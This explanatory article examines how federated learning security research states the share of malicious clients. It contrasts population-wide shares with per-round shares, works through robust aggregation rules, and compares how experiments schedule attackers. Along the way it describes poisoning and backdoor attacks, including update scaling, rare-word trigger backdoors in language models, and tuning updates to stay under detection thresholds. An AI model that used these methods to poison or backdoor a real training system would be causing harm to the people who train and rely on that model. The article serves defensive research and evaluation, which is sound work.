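# Fixed ratios of honest to malicious clients in federated learning security research

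## What is federated learning, and which share of attackers does a security claim refer to?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which merges the clients' changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in the component that recognises the words "Hey Siri".

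The server in such a system cannot inspect the clients it depends on, and some of them may be hostile. Researchers who propose a defence therefore usually report how well it works against a given percentage of malicious clients. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 50 papers on defences, reports that 20% is a common benchmark. Such a percentage can refer to all the clients in the system or only to the few that train in a particular round. The two percentages are always equal in some systems but can differ widely in others, where a defence that is safe when 20% of all clients are malicious may face a round in which 60% are.

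### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It and its variants remain among the most popular in practice, as Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, report from Google. Training runs in rounds. With N clients in the whole system, a round goes as follows:

1. The server picks n of the N clients at random. These n clients are the round's cohort.
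2. The server sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters).
3. Each client in the cohort trains the model on its own data, normally by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's error on them, makes that change and moves on to the next batch. It may go through its data several times.
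4. Each client returns its new parameters, or just the difference between new and old. Either one counts as the client's update.
5. The server averages the updates, and the result is the model for the next round.

In the original algorithm, clients with more data count for more. If client i in the cohort has dᵢ training examples and ends up with parameters wᵢ, the new model is

w = (d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + dₙwₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

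so a phone with 600 examples pulls the model twice as hard as a phone with 300. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, a paper on defending against hidden manipulation, drop the weights and take the plain mean. When all clients hold equal amounts of data the two formulas agree.

Each round uses n clients instead of all N for efficiency. Communication is the main bottleneck when the clients are phones, and McMahan and colleagues found that adding more clients to a round brought diminishing returns. Nobody was thinking about attackers at this point, but the choice affects security because the make-up of the cohort changes from round to round.

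How much it changes depends on the setting. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device federated learning, among very many phones or similar devices, from cross-silo federated learning, among a few organisations such as hospitals or banks. In the cross-device setting, n is a tiny fraction of N. Khan and colleagues define the cross-silo setting as one where every client takes part in every round (full participation), so n = N.

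### What the server cannot see, and what attackers do with it

The main attraction of federated learning is that the training data never leave the client. This protection is incomplete, since a dishonest server can sometimes infer private details from an individual update. Many systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update of many clients. Daly and colleagues count secure aggregation among the main advances since the first generation of systems.

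This kind of privacy makes malicious clients harder to detect. A server that receives an odd update cannot inspect the data behind it to find out whether the client is malicious or merely unusual, and under secure aggregation it cannot inspect the individual update either. An attacker who controls a client can exploit this in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's examples or their labels, then lets the training run as normal. In update poisoning, the client skips the prescribed training and sends whatever numbers suit the attacker. Poisoned data also produce a poisoned update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning. The malicious client may be a real device that the attacker has taken over or a fake one that the attacker has created. Theoretical papers call both "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a participant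 that may send anything.

Attackers also differ in their goals. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse overall. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to err only on inputs the attacker has chosen or marked, and to work normally otherwise. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds. The attacker can tie the error to a small visual mark added to the picture, or to a feature some pictures already have, such as the colour of the car.

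A backdoor is hard to notice because it barely changes a model's accuracy on clean inputs, the usual measure of quality. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a defence against backdoors, reports an attack on an undefended model for reading handwritten digits. The attacked model still classified 98.7% of clean images correctly, but it gave the attacker's answer on every image carrying the attacker's mark, an attack success rate of 100%. Backdoors may also need fewer malicious clients than untargeted attacks, and Avent and colleagues note that a single round can be enough to plant one.

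Averaging doesn't protect against malicious updates, since a single client can move the average anywhere by sending large enough numbers. Most defences therefore replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of outlying updates but only works if few enough of the updates in a round are malicious. Because this limit applies to each round, it matters which group of clients a stated share of attackers is measured against.

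### Three assumptions that look alike

Some notation helps to keep the quantities apart. The last column gives the values for a small example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | clients in the whole system | 100 |
| b | malicious clients among the N | 40 |
| ρ = b/N | population share | 40% |
| n | clients in one round's cohort | 10 |
| X | malicious clients in that cohort; X/n is the round share | varies |
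| q | tolerance: the number of malicious updates per round that a defence is built or set to withstand | 4 |
| T | number of rounds | any |

Papers use different letters for these quantities. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) uses n for the total number of clients. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) uses q for the population share and ρ for the round share. A formula from either paper needs to be converted to the notation in the table above before it can be compared with the table.

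A statement such as "we assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious" can then mean any of the following:

- The population bound: ρ is below some limit, often one half.
- The round bound: X is at most q in every one of the T rounds.
- The fixed round ratio: X is the same chosen number in every round.

All three appear in the literature. Allouah and colleagues assume only the population bound and then ask what n and q must be for the round bound to hold with high probability. They report that Data and Diggavi (2021) assumed the round bound itself, with malicious clients making up less than a third of the cohort in every round, and they object that this need not be true. The fixed round ratio appears in the *FLIP* experiments, where Zhang and colleagues "randomly" select 10 of 100 clients in each round, always with 4 attackers and 6 honest clients. Syros and colleagues criticise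 this as "artificially tampering with the randomness of client selection".

The assumptions differ in kind as well as in strength. The population bound concerns the attacker's resources, meaning how many clients someone could take over or invent. The round bound concerns how the draws turn out, which the server can influence somewhat because it sets n and q. A fixed round ratio can exist only in a simulation. A real server would have to identify the malicious clients to put exactly four of them into every cohort, and if it could do that, it would exclude them.

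### A case with 100 clients

In the table's example, 40 of the 100 clients are malicious, and 10 clients are selected at random in each round. The population bound holds, since 40% is below one half. The average cohort contains ρn = 4 attackers. Most robust aggregation rules require the tolerance q to be below half the cohort, so q can be at most 4 for ten clients. This equals the average number of attackers, so the defence appears to be set correctly.

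Random sampling makes every group of ten clients equally likely, so X, the number of attackers in a round, can be anything from 0 to 10. Counting the possible groups shows that exactly four attackers appear in only about 26% of rounds, so the fixed round ratio fails in most rounds. Five or more appear in about 36% of rounds, which breaks the round bound. The population bound holds in every round, but it doesn't guarantee the fixed round ratio or the round bound.

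A smaller share of malicious clients in the population makes bad rounds rarer but doesn't rule them out. Maric and Abbas point out that with 10% malicious clients overall, a small cohort can still be 50%, 75% or 100% malicious. They also consider attackers who take part at a different rate from honest clients. By their formula, if malicious clients make up 10% of the population and are twice as likely to take part as honest ones, they supply about 18% of participants on average, and individual rounds can exceed that by chance.

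Knowing the share of attackers in each cohort does not tell us their share of the population either. Four attackers in every cohort of ten could come from 40 malicious clients out of 100 who take turns, or from only four who return every round, a population share of 4%. If there are 40 attackers, holding X at 4 makes the defence's task easier than it would be in reality, because it removes all the rounds in which attackers would have made up half the cohort or more. If there are only four, the defence faces far more attackers than it would in reality, because random sampling would select all four in only about one round in 19,000.

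### Where the distinction disappears

Under full participation, every cohort is the whole population, so X = b in every round and the round share X/n equals the population share ρ. The ratio therefore stays constant without researchers having to fix it, and a population bound and a round bound with the same limit are equivalent. If ten hospitals all train in every round, "at most two are malicious" limits the attackers both in the group and in each round.

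Much of the theory was developed for full participation. According to Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, most existing methods for coping with Byzantine clients assume it. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) makes the stronger claim that all existing methods with provable robustness need full or nearly full participation, or else extra assumptions. This probably explains why the round bound and the population bound are so easy to confuse, since they were interchangeable in the original theorems. The distinction matters when someone applies the same theorem to a system that samples its clients, because the aggregation rule needs the round bound, which the population bound no longer guarantees.

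The sources differ in emphasis on how much harm follows when the round bound fails. *Theoretical Foundations* warns that a malicious majority can destroy the whole training in a single round. Maric and Abbas are more cautious, saying that a breach means the robustness guarantee no longer applies, while actual damage depends on the aggregation rule, the attack, the spread of the honest updates and the current state of the model. The two positions are compatible, since the first describes the worst an attacker could do and the second what may happen in a given run. A count of rounds with X above q therefore measures how often the guarantee stops applying, but measuring how often the model breaks requires an experiment in which X can vary.

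## Why do defences assume that attackers stay below a set share?

A server that has no information about its clients except their updates can only compare those updates with one another. Suppose ten clients each send one number, and five send 1 while the other five send 100. The correct result is 1 if the first five are honest and 100 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule for combining them gives the same result, which must be wrong in at least one case, and in both if it is a compromise such as 50.5.

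*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves that if half or more of the clients may be malicious, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a result within a distance ε of the value that suits the honest clients best, however large ε is. The smallest case has two clients, one of them malicious. If the honest client's best value is x, the malicious client can behave exactly like an honest client whose best value is x + 2ε + δ, where δ is any positive number. A result within ε of the first value is at most x + ε, while a result within ε of the second is at least x + ε + δ. No result satisfies both, and the server cannot tell which client is honest. The server could choose between the two at random, but it would then follow the malicious client about half the time.

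Attackers who hold more than half of the cohort are in an even better position, because any rule that favours the larger group will select their updates every time. They have to act together, though. If five malicious clients send unrelated vectors, they don't resemble a consistent honest group, and the server may still recognise the honest clients. The argument also fails if the server has other evidence, such as trusted data or records of earlier rounds, which some defences use. Without such evidence, one half is the limit for every rule, and some rules have a lower limit.

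### How each rule depends on the tolerance

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that plain averaging, like any other fixed weighted sum, tolerates no malicious clients. For example, if nine honest clients each send 1, an attacker who knows this can make the average −50 by sending −509.

The trimmed mean is the simplest repair. For each coordinate of the updates, the server sorts the n clients' values, drops the q largest and the q smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2q. With ten clients and q = 2, it tolerates two attackers. If eight honest clients send 1 and two attackers send 100, the server drops both 100s and two of the 1s, and the average is 1. If seven honest clients send 1 and three attackers send 100, one 100 survives alongside five 1s, and the average is 105/6 = 17.5. If the three attackers each sent a million instead, the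 average would be about 166,668. A single attacker above the tolerance therefore removes any limit on the damage, and having few attackers in other rounds doesn't compensate for it.

A cautious server could set q as high as possible, but it would then discard most of the honest clients' work. With ten clients and q = 4, it would use only the two middle values in each coordinate. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that the share trimmed at each end must be at least the attackers' share and below one half, and that setting it higher than necessary weakens the guarantee. In one of their experiments, 40 machines trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and two of them (5%) swapped the labels in their data (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but was 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The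 researchers had set the trimmed share to 5%, exactly the attackers' share, which the operator of a real system would rarely know.

The median takes the middle value in each coordinate, and its definition does not include q. It gives 1 for the seven 1s and three 100s that made the trimmed mean fail. With five of each it gives 50.5, and with six 100s it gives 100. Its limit is fixed at one half, because the median is certain to lie between two honest values only if honest clients are in the majority. The formal guarantee from Yin and colleagues has a slightly lower limit, because the attackers' share plus allowances for chance variation between clients must stay below one half. In the digit experiment the median reached 87.2%, slightly better than the trimmed mean, without needing the number of attackers as an input.

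Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, works on whole updates and selects one of them. An obvious way to select would be to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat this. One of them sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum avoids the trap by counting only near neighbours:

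1. For each update, the server finds the n − q − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the update's score.
3. It takes the update with the lowest score as the result of the round.

At most q of the neighbours can be malicious, so at least n − 2q − 2 are honest. The proof needs this number to be positive, which gives the condition n > 2q + 2. Krum can then select a malicious update only if it lies reasonably close to some honest ones. The condition allows at most three malicious clients out of ten, or eight out of 20. The average cohort in the earlier example of 100 clients contains four attackers, so Krum's guarantee would not cover it. The guarantee would also not cover the fixed cohorts in the *FLIP* experiments, which have the same make-up.

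Krum selects one update and discards the rest, so practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the m updates with the best scores. The 2017 proof covers only a slower version, in which the server picks one update, removes it and repeats the procedure. That version needs n > 2q + 2 + m, so the condition gets stricter as m grows. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the server could score the updates once and average the best m. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove that it can, for any m up to n − q, if n > 2q. Their scores count one more neighbour than the original Krum. They describe the result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly adapted version, also for q below n/2.

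Clustering defences group updates by similarity, and the server must then choose which group to keep. Discarding the smaller group is correct only when honest clients outnumber malicious ones, so the condition is again n > 2q. Some defences depend on an honest majority more than once. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FLAME as first clustering the updates by direction, then shrinking the accepted ones to the median length and adding noise. The median length is a sensible limit only if most of the lengths used to calculate it come from honest clients.

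### What a robustness guarantee promises

Real honest updates differ from one another because the clients hold different data. A malicious update can hide among these differences, so even a round within the tolerance leaves some error. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a definition that measures this error, and Allouah and colleagues adopted it for sampled clients in 2024. In the notation used here, an aggregation rule A is (n, q, κ)-robust if q < n/2 and, for any updates w₁, …, wₙ and any group S of n − q of them,

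‖A(w₁, …, wₙ) − w̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖wᵢ − w̄‖² over the updates i in S)

The symbols mean the following:

- n and q are the cohort size and the tolerance, as before.
- A(w₁, …, wₙ) is the rule's result.
- S is a group of n − q updates that might be the honest ones. The server doesn't know which group is honest, so the inequality has to hold for every possible choice of S.
- w̄ is the plain average of the updates in S, which is what the server would like to obtain.
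- ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance, so the left side is the squared error of the result.
- κ, the robustness coefficient, is the largest permitted ratio between that squared error and the spread of the honest updates.

If all the honest updates are identical, their spread is zero and the rule must return their common value exactly. This gives a short second proof that q must stay below half the number of updates. Suppose there are ten updates, five 0s and five 1s, and q = 5. Either group could be the honest one, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1.

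The same kind of reasoning shows that the guarantee weakens well before half. Take ten updates and q = 2, and suppose that eight are 0 and two are 1. The eight 0s might be the honest group, so the rule has to return 0. But the honest group might also consist of the two 1s and six of the 0s, with the attackers hiding behind the other two 0s. The honest average is then 0.25, the squared error is 0.0625 and the spread is 0.1875, so κ cannot be less than one third. In general no rule can have a κ below q/(n − 2q). Allouah, Gupta and colleagues give this limit along with values for the common rules, which work out as follows for ten updates:

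| Tolerance q | Lower limit for any rule | Trimmed mean | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.75 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | no finite value | – | – | – |

The values for the three rules leave out constant factors, so they are more useful for seeing how each guarantee changes with q than for ranking the rules. They follow the later analysis of Krum, which allows any q below half the number of updates. The exact coefficients are harder to find. When Multi-Krum averages eight of ten updates and q = 2, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues give a coefficient between about 1.3 and 4.4.

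The coefficient κ matters because longer training doesn't remove its effect. *Fixing by Mixing* analyses gradient descent in which every client takes part in every round. It measures progress by the slope of the honest clients' average error, which is zero where no small change to the model would help. After T rounds, the squared slope at the model the server chooses is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where G² bounds how far the honest clients' own slopes differ from their average. More rounds reduce only the second term. Setting q too high therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole of training, while setting it too low leaves no guarantee in any round where X exceeds q.

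### A bound inherited from distributed computing

The term "Byzantine" for such failures goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease on computers that must agree even though some of them send false messages. Researchers later applied the idea to optimisation. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) introduces the problem of minimising a combined cost function when some machines are faulty, and proves a limit on how many of the honest machines' cost functions can meaningfully influence the result. The tolerable share of faulty machines depends on the architecture. Liu and colleagues explain that a system with a trusted server can tolerate any share below one half under suitable conditions, but machines that must simulate the server by exchanging messages need the share to be below one third.

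This research usually assumes that every machine on a fixed list takes part in every round. Blanchard and colleagues had machines in a data centre in mind, and gave stalled processes and biased samples of data as possible causes of failure. Their server sends the model to all n workers in every round and counts a missing reply as a vector of zeros. Liu and colleagues conclude that a machine that doesn't reply must be faulty, so their server removes it permanently and lowers both n and the assumed number of faults. That is reasonable for machines that are supposed to reply every time, but in federated learning on phones, most clients are absent from any given round, and the server can't tell from a client's absence whether it is honest.

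In 2018, Yin and colleagues had already named federated learning, which uses people's own devices, such as phones, as a setting where the security problem is especially serious, because those devices are unpredictable and open to coordinated attack. But their algorithms send the model to every machine in every round, so they never had to say whether the attackers' share in their theorems is a share of all machines or of those in a given round.

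### The bound under client sampling

When Data and Diggavi at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended the theory to sampled clients, they had to choose whether to limit the malicious share of all clients or of those selected in each round. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020) requires the malicious share of all clients to be below n/(4N), where n is the number of clients selected in each round and N is the total. This keeps attackers below a quarter of the selected clients even if the server selects every attacker at once. In a footnote, Data and Diggavi call that "an unlikely event" and say that the method can really withstand attackers making up just under a quarter of the selected clients. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data* (2021) instead assumes that slightly less than a third of the clients selected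 in each round are malicious, an assumption that Allouah and colleagues criticised as untrue in general.

The assumption is certain to hold only if the whole population contains very few malicious clients. If at most a third of any cohort the server could pick may be malicious, the whole system can contain no more malicious clients than a third of one cohort. With 100 clients and cohorts of ten, the limit is three malicious clients. Data and Diggavi mention systems with tens or hundreds of millions of clients, from which the server samples tens of thousands. For a cohort of 10,000 from 100 million clients, the limit would be 3,333 malicious clients, or about 0.003% of the population.

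In the 2021 paper, they acknowledge this worst case but argue that it is unrealistic to expect the server to select all the malicious clients in every round, because connections are unreliable and the attacker cannot control them. However, the bound can fail even when the server selects only some of the malicious clients. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious, about 62% of possible ten-client cohorts contain four or more of them, which exceeds one third.

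Their main theorem allows a small probability of failure, but that probability comes from the random choice of training examples on each client's device and doesn't include the chance of selecting an unlucky cohort. The algorithm lets the server pick an "arbitrary" subset of clients, so that chance can't be calculated. The criticism from Allouah and colleagues is therefore fair, at least wherever the population contains more attackers than the strict limit allows.

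### Does the server have to know the number of attackers?

The server has to be told even the malicious share of the whole client population. In *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023) write that many earlier defences need the number of attackers to decide how many updates to remove. They consider this assumption unrealistic because clients in a real system come and go all the time. Allouah and colleagues defend a closely related assumption, that the server knows an upper limit on the malicious share of the population. They call it standard and "essential for obtaining tight robustness guarantees", even when every client takes part.

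The trimmed mean needs only an upper limit on the number of attackers, which is easier to supply than an exact number. This limit, q, can be any value that is at least the true number of attackers and below half the number of clients. The median does not need this number, but it works only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

Knowing more than that makes the guarantee tighter, as the table's row for q = 0 shows. If the server knows there are no attackers, the trimmed mean trims nothing and equals the average, so its error is zero, while the median and Krum still have a coefficient of about 1. Suppose that nine honest clients send 1 and a tenth, whose data are unusual but genuine, sends 11. The average is 2, but the median is 1 however large the tenth client's value is. A server that protects itself against the largest possible minority of attackers therefore loses accuracy in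 rounds that contain none. *Fixing by Mixing* reduces the error to the best achievable order by first replacing each update with the average of its n − q nearest neighbours (counting the update itself) and then applying a rule such as the median. The server again needs q to know how many neighbours to average.

Wan and colleagues avoid q differently. Their server gives each update an outlier score and uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to split the updates into two groups. It keeps both groups if they are similar, and otherwise drops the one with the higher scores. An earlier step rejects any update whose direction is almost the same as another's, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in their experiments, on the grounds that honest clients are never that similar. That step can catch any number of identical attackers. But it replaces an assumption about the number of attackers with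 one about how honest clients behave, and attackers who know the threshold can vary their updates enough to stay below it. The larger group probably still gets the lower outlier scores, since detectors of this kind usually measure each update's distance from the centre of all the updates.

Papers on new defences still state the bound. *Hammer and Anvil* describes an honest majority as a common assumption in federated learning security, which would allow nine malicious clients among 20. The experiments stop at eight because Krum, one of the defences tested, requires that limit. Keeping attackers below the limit was not enough to protect the system. The attacks that Fenaux and colleagues designed broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and some with only one. These attackers knew the defence and saw all the honest updates before sending their own, which is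 more than most real attackers could manage.

The theory in *Hammer and Anvil* also relies directly on the bound, because Fenaux and colleagues argue that outlying updates are probably malicious on the grounds that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. They state this limit for all the clients in the system, but in their general description of training, the server sends the model to only a subset in each round. The argument holds if the subset includes every client, but if a smaller subset has a malicious majority, the outlying updates may well be the honest ones.

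## How do experiments fix the number of attackers, and does it change their results?

Robust aggregation rules work only if few enough of a round's updates are malicious, so anyone who tests them in a simulation has to decide how attackers enter each round. Researchers do this in several ways, and the choice can greatly change the share of updates that the same attackers supply. Suppose 2 of 100 clients are malicious and training lasts 100 rounds. The server selects ten clients per round, except under full participation, where it uses all 100.

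| Design | Malicious clients in a round | Malicious updates in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full participation | always 2 of 100 | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |
| Fixed round ratio | always 2 of 10 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Fixed frequency | 1 in every fifth round, otherwise none | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Single-shot | each attacker joins one round only | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Random sampling | 0, 1 or 2, depending on the draw | 20 of 1,000 (2%) on average |

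The fixed round ratio gives the two attackers ten times as many updates as random sampling would, and the single-shot design gives them a tenth as many. Fixed frequency gives them the same average number as random sampling but removes the variation around it. A researcher using the fixed ratio could describe these two clients as "20% malicious", while one sampling at random would report 2%.

### The designs in use

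If every client trains in every round, experimenters don't have to decide which clients to include each time. Khan and colleagues took this approach when they re-tested existing defences on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. They used 300 writers as clients and made 60 of them malicious.

The *FLIP* experiments are the clearest example of a fixed round ratio, with four attackers and six honest clients in every cohort. Zhang and colleagues used this cohort with two attack schedules. In the single-shot attack, there may be several attackers, but each takes part in only one round. In the continuous attack, the attackers take part in every round from the start of the attack until training ends. Both attacks begin after the model has converged, because an earlier study had found that a model attacked from the first round may never become accurate.

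Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, defined the fixed-frequency attack so that it could stand in for random sampling. If a share ρ of all clients is malicious, a random cohort of n clients contains ρn attackers on average. One attacker every f rounds gives an average of 1/f per round. The two averages are equal when

f = 1/(ρn)

With 30 clients per round, an attacker appears in every round (f = 1) if 3.3% of all clients are malicious, and in every tenth round (f = 10) if 0.33% are.

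*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, uses true random sampling by default. The attacker controls 10% of all clients, and a malicious client attacks whenever the server selects it during a window of 300 rounds. The researchers chose this design for its realism after finding that the set-ups in earlier papers differed in almost every respect, including the number of attackers and how they enter a round.

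Readers can't identify a design from its name, because researchers use the names differently. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), a paper on long-lasting backdoors, calls an attack "fixed-frequency" if the attacker controls exactly one device in each round it joins. In most of the paper's experiments, the attacker joins consecutive rounds. Dao and colleagues call an attack "multi-shot" if attackers can return during a window of rounds. They apply the term both to papers that force the attackers into every round and to their own random draws.

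### Why researchers fix the schedule

Random sampling makes results noisy because the attacker joins more rounds in some runs than in others. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, Yoo and Kwak (2022) studied backdoors in language models that react to rare trigger words. In one experiment, one of 100 clients was malicious, and the server selected ten clients per round for 50 rounds. Under random sampling, the attacker would join five rounds on average, but two or fewer in about 11% of runs and eight or more in about 12%. A researcher comparing two attacks could easily mistake a lucky draw for a better method. To reduce the variance between trials, Yoo and Kwak made the attacker join at regular intervals when they compared methods. They switched to random sampling for the experiments on defences because it "better resembles the real-world case".

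Fixed frequency also lets a small simulation represent a very small population share. Yoo and Kwak wanted to study a share of 0.1%, which is a tenth of a client in a population of 100. By the formula above, such an attacker appears once every 100 rounds, so they simulated it with two attacks in 200 rounds. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, two attacks were enough to bring backdoor accuracy above 90%. But the regular schedule guarantees those attacks. If one of 1,000 clients were malicious and the server drew ten at random each round, the attacker would never be selected in about 13% of 200-round runs. The result therefore shows what two attacks can do, but is weaker evidence of how often an attacker with so few clients would succeed.

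Sun and colleagues gave two further reasons for using a fixed schedule. It makes it easier to see in a graph whether an attack happened in a particular round. They also found it slightly better for the attacker, and they wanted to test defences against a strong opponent. The continuous attack in *FLIP* has a similar purpose, since Zhang and colleagues describe it as stronger and stealthier than the single-shot attack.

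Researchers also copy earlier setups so that readers can compare results. Zhang and colleagues took both *FLIP* schedules from earlier attack papers, and Khan and colleagues kept the usual 20% share of malicious clients for the same reason.

These are good reasons to use a fixed schedule in a laboratory, although a real server could not impose one without knowing which clients are malicious. Having four attackers in every cohort of ten is a severe test because the attack never pauses, but it doesn't test how a defence that needs an honest majority performs in rounds where at least half the cohort is malicious.

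### Regular attacks compared with random ones

Sun and colleagues compared the two schedules on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 3,383 writers as clients and 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s, but only in the handwriting of 30 chosen people. They tested both schedules with 3.3% and 0.33% of clients malicious, with and without a limit on the length of the attacker's updates. The schedules behaved similarly in all these tests, with fixed frequency slightly more effective.

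The form of the attack probably explains much of this. A lone attacker in this experiment multiplies its update so that, after averaging, its model replaces the shared one. If several attackers are selected for the same round, they split that one update evenly, so a second attacker adds nothing. With 3.3% of clients malicious, random sampling leaves about 36% of rounds without an attacker and puts two or more in about 26%. The fixed schedule puts exactly one attacker in every round. This gives it an advantage, but a modest one if the backdoor persists through the rounds without an attacker under random sampling.

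The share of malicious clients in the population affected the attack more than the schedule did. Sun and colleagues found that, under either schedule, the attack worked less well when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

Their comparison supports fixed frequency as a substitute for random sampling when attackers are rare, but it doesn't justify a fixed ratio of four in ten. With 3.3% of clients malicious, a cohort of 30 will practically never contain 15 attackers, so neither schedule produced rounds in which half the cohort was malicious. The study's main defence was norm clipping, which shortens any update that exceeds a set length and has no tolerance q at which a guarantee suddenly ends. With a rule that does have such a tolerance, such as the trimmed mean, two schedules with the same average number of attackers can give very different results if only one of them sometimes exceeds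 q.

The spacing of attacks matters too, because honest updates gradually erase a backdoor. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with an attack that changes only the parameters honest clients rarely change much. They measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the last attack for which it still works more than 50% of the time. Their main task was predicting the next word in Reddit comments, with 8,000 devices, ten of which took part in each round.

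When the attacker joined only every second round, the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor fell from 17 rounds to 11, and that of a *Neurotoxin* backdoor fell from 70 to 51. The comparison appears to be between 40 consecutive attacks and 40 attacks spread over 80 rounds. If so, both attackers sent the same number of malicious updates, and the gaps between attacks alone shortened the lifespan by about a third for the ordinary backdoor and a quarter for *Neurotoxin*.

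The number of attacks had a much larger effect. Raising it from 40 to 100 consecutive rounds lengthened the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 108, and the *Neurotoxin* backdoor's from 70 to 173. The researcher's choice of how many rounds an attacker may join therefore determines much of the result. Zhang and colleagues call the every-second-round test a variable-frequency attack, but its gaps are all equal. It doesn't cover the mix of long gaps and clustered attacks that random sampling would produce.

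### One attack or many

The schedule had its largest effect in the *FLIP* results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the backdoor's success rate under the trimmed mean was 5.81% in the single-shot attack and 91.84% in the continuous attack. Without any defence, the rates were similar, at 80.46% and 84.73%. The trimmed mean would therefore seem to almost eliminate backdoors if only the single-shot attack were tested, and to make them slightly worse if only the continuous attack were tested.

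Over 60 rounds, four attackers who join every round send 240 malicious updates, while four single-shot attackers send four in total. The *FLIP* comparison of these schedules does not isolate the effect of the schedule, because clients also trained for ten passes through their data in the single-shot setting and five in the continuous one. Training for fewer passes could help or hurt the attackers, since it makes a malicious update weaker but also harder to recognise.

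BackFed provides a second comparison on the same photographs, with 100 clients and ten per round, as in *FLIP*. It differs mainly in that Dao and colleagues made only ten of the 100 clients malicious, and these attackers return whenever they are randomly sampled. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent. FoolsGold is a defence that gives less weight to updates that closely resemble one another.

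| Defence | *FLIP*, single-shot | *FLIP*, four attackers every round | BackFed, single-shot | BackFed, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 80.5 | 84.7 | 99.4 | 58.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.8 | 91.8 | 0.8 | 82.6 |
| Median | 2.4 | 70.0 | 49.8 | 59.5 |
| FoolsGold | 3.7 | 78.3 | 100.0 | 86.5 |
| Krum | 9.5 | 18.8 | 75.8 | 5.1 |

The trimmed mean shows the same pattern in both studies, although cohorts in BackFed contained only one attacker on average, compared with four in *FLIP*. With ten malicious clients among 100, random sampling puts five or more into a cohort of ten only about once in 1,500 rounds, so the 300-round attack must have succeeded almost entirely in rounds with an honest majority. The high fixed ratio in *FLIP* therefore does not explain why the trimmed mean failed there. Far fewer attackers can also plant a backdoor if they participate repeatedly.

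Dao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. In their single-shot attack, the malicious clients enlarge their updates to replace the shared model at once, which makes those updates outliers that the trimmed mean can remove. In the longer attack, they send updates that differ only slightly from honest ones. The BackFed columns therefore compare two attacks as well as two schedules. This is partly unavoidable, because an attacker with only one chance has to send a large update, while one who can return has time for small ones.

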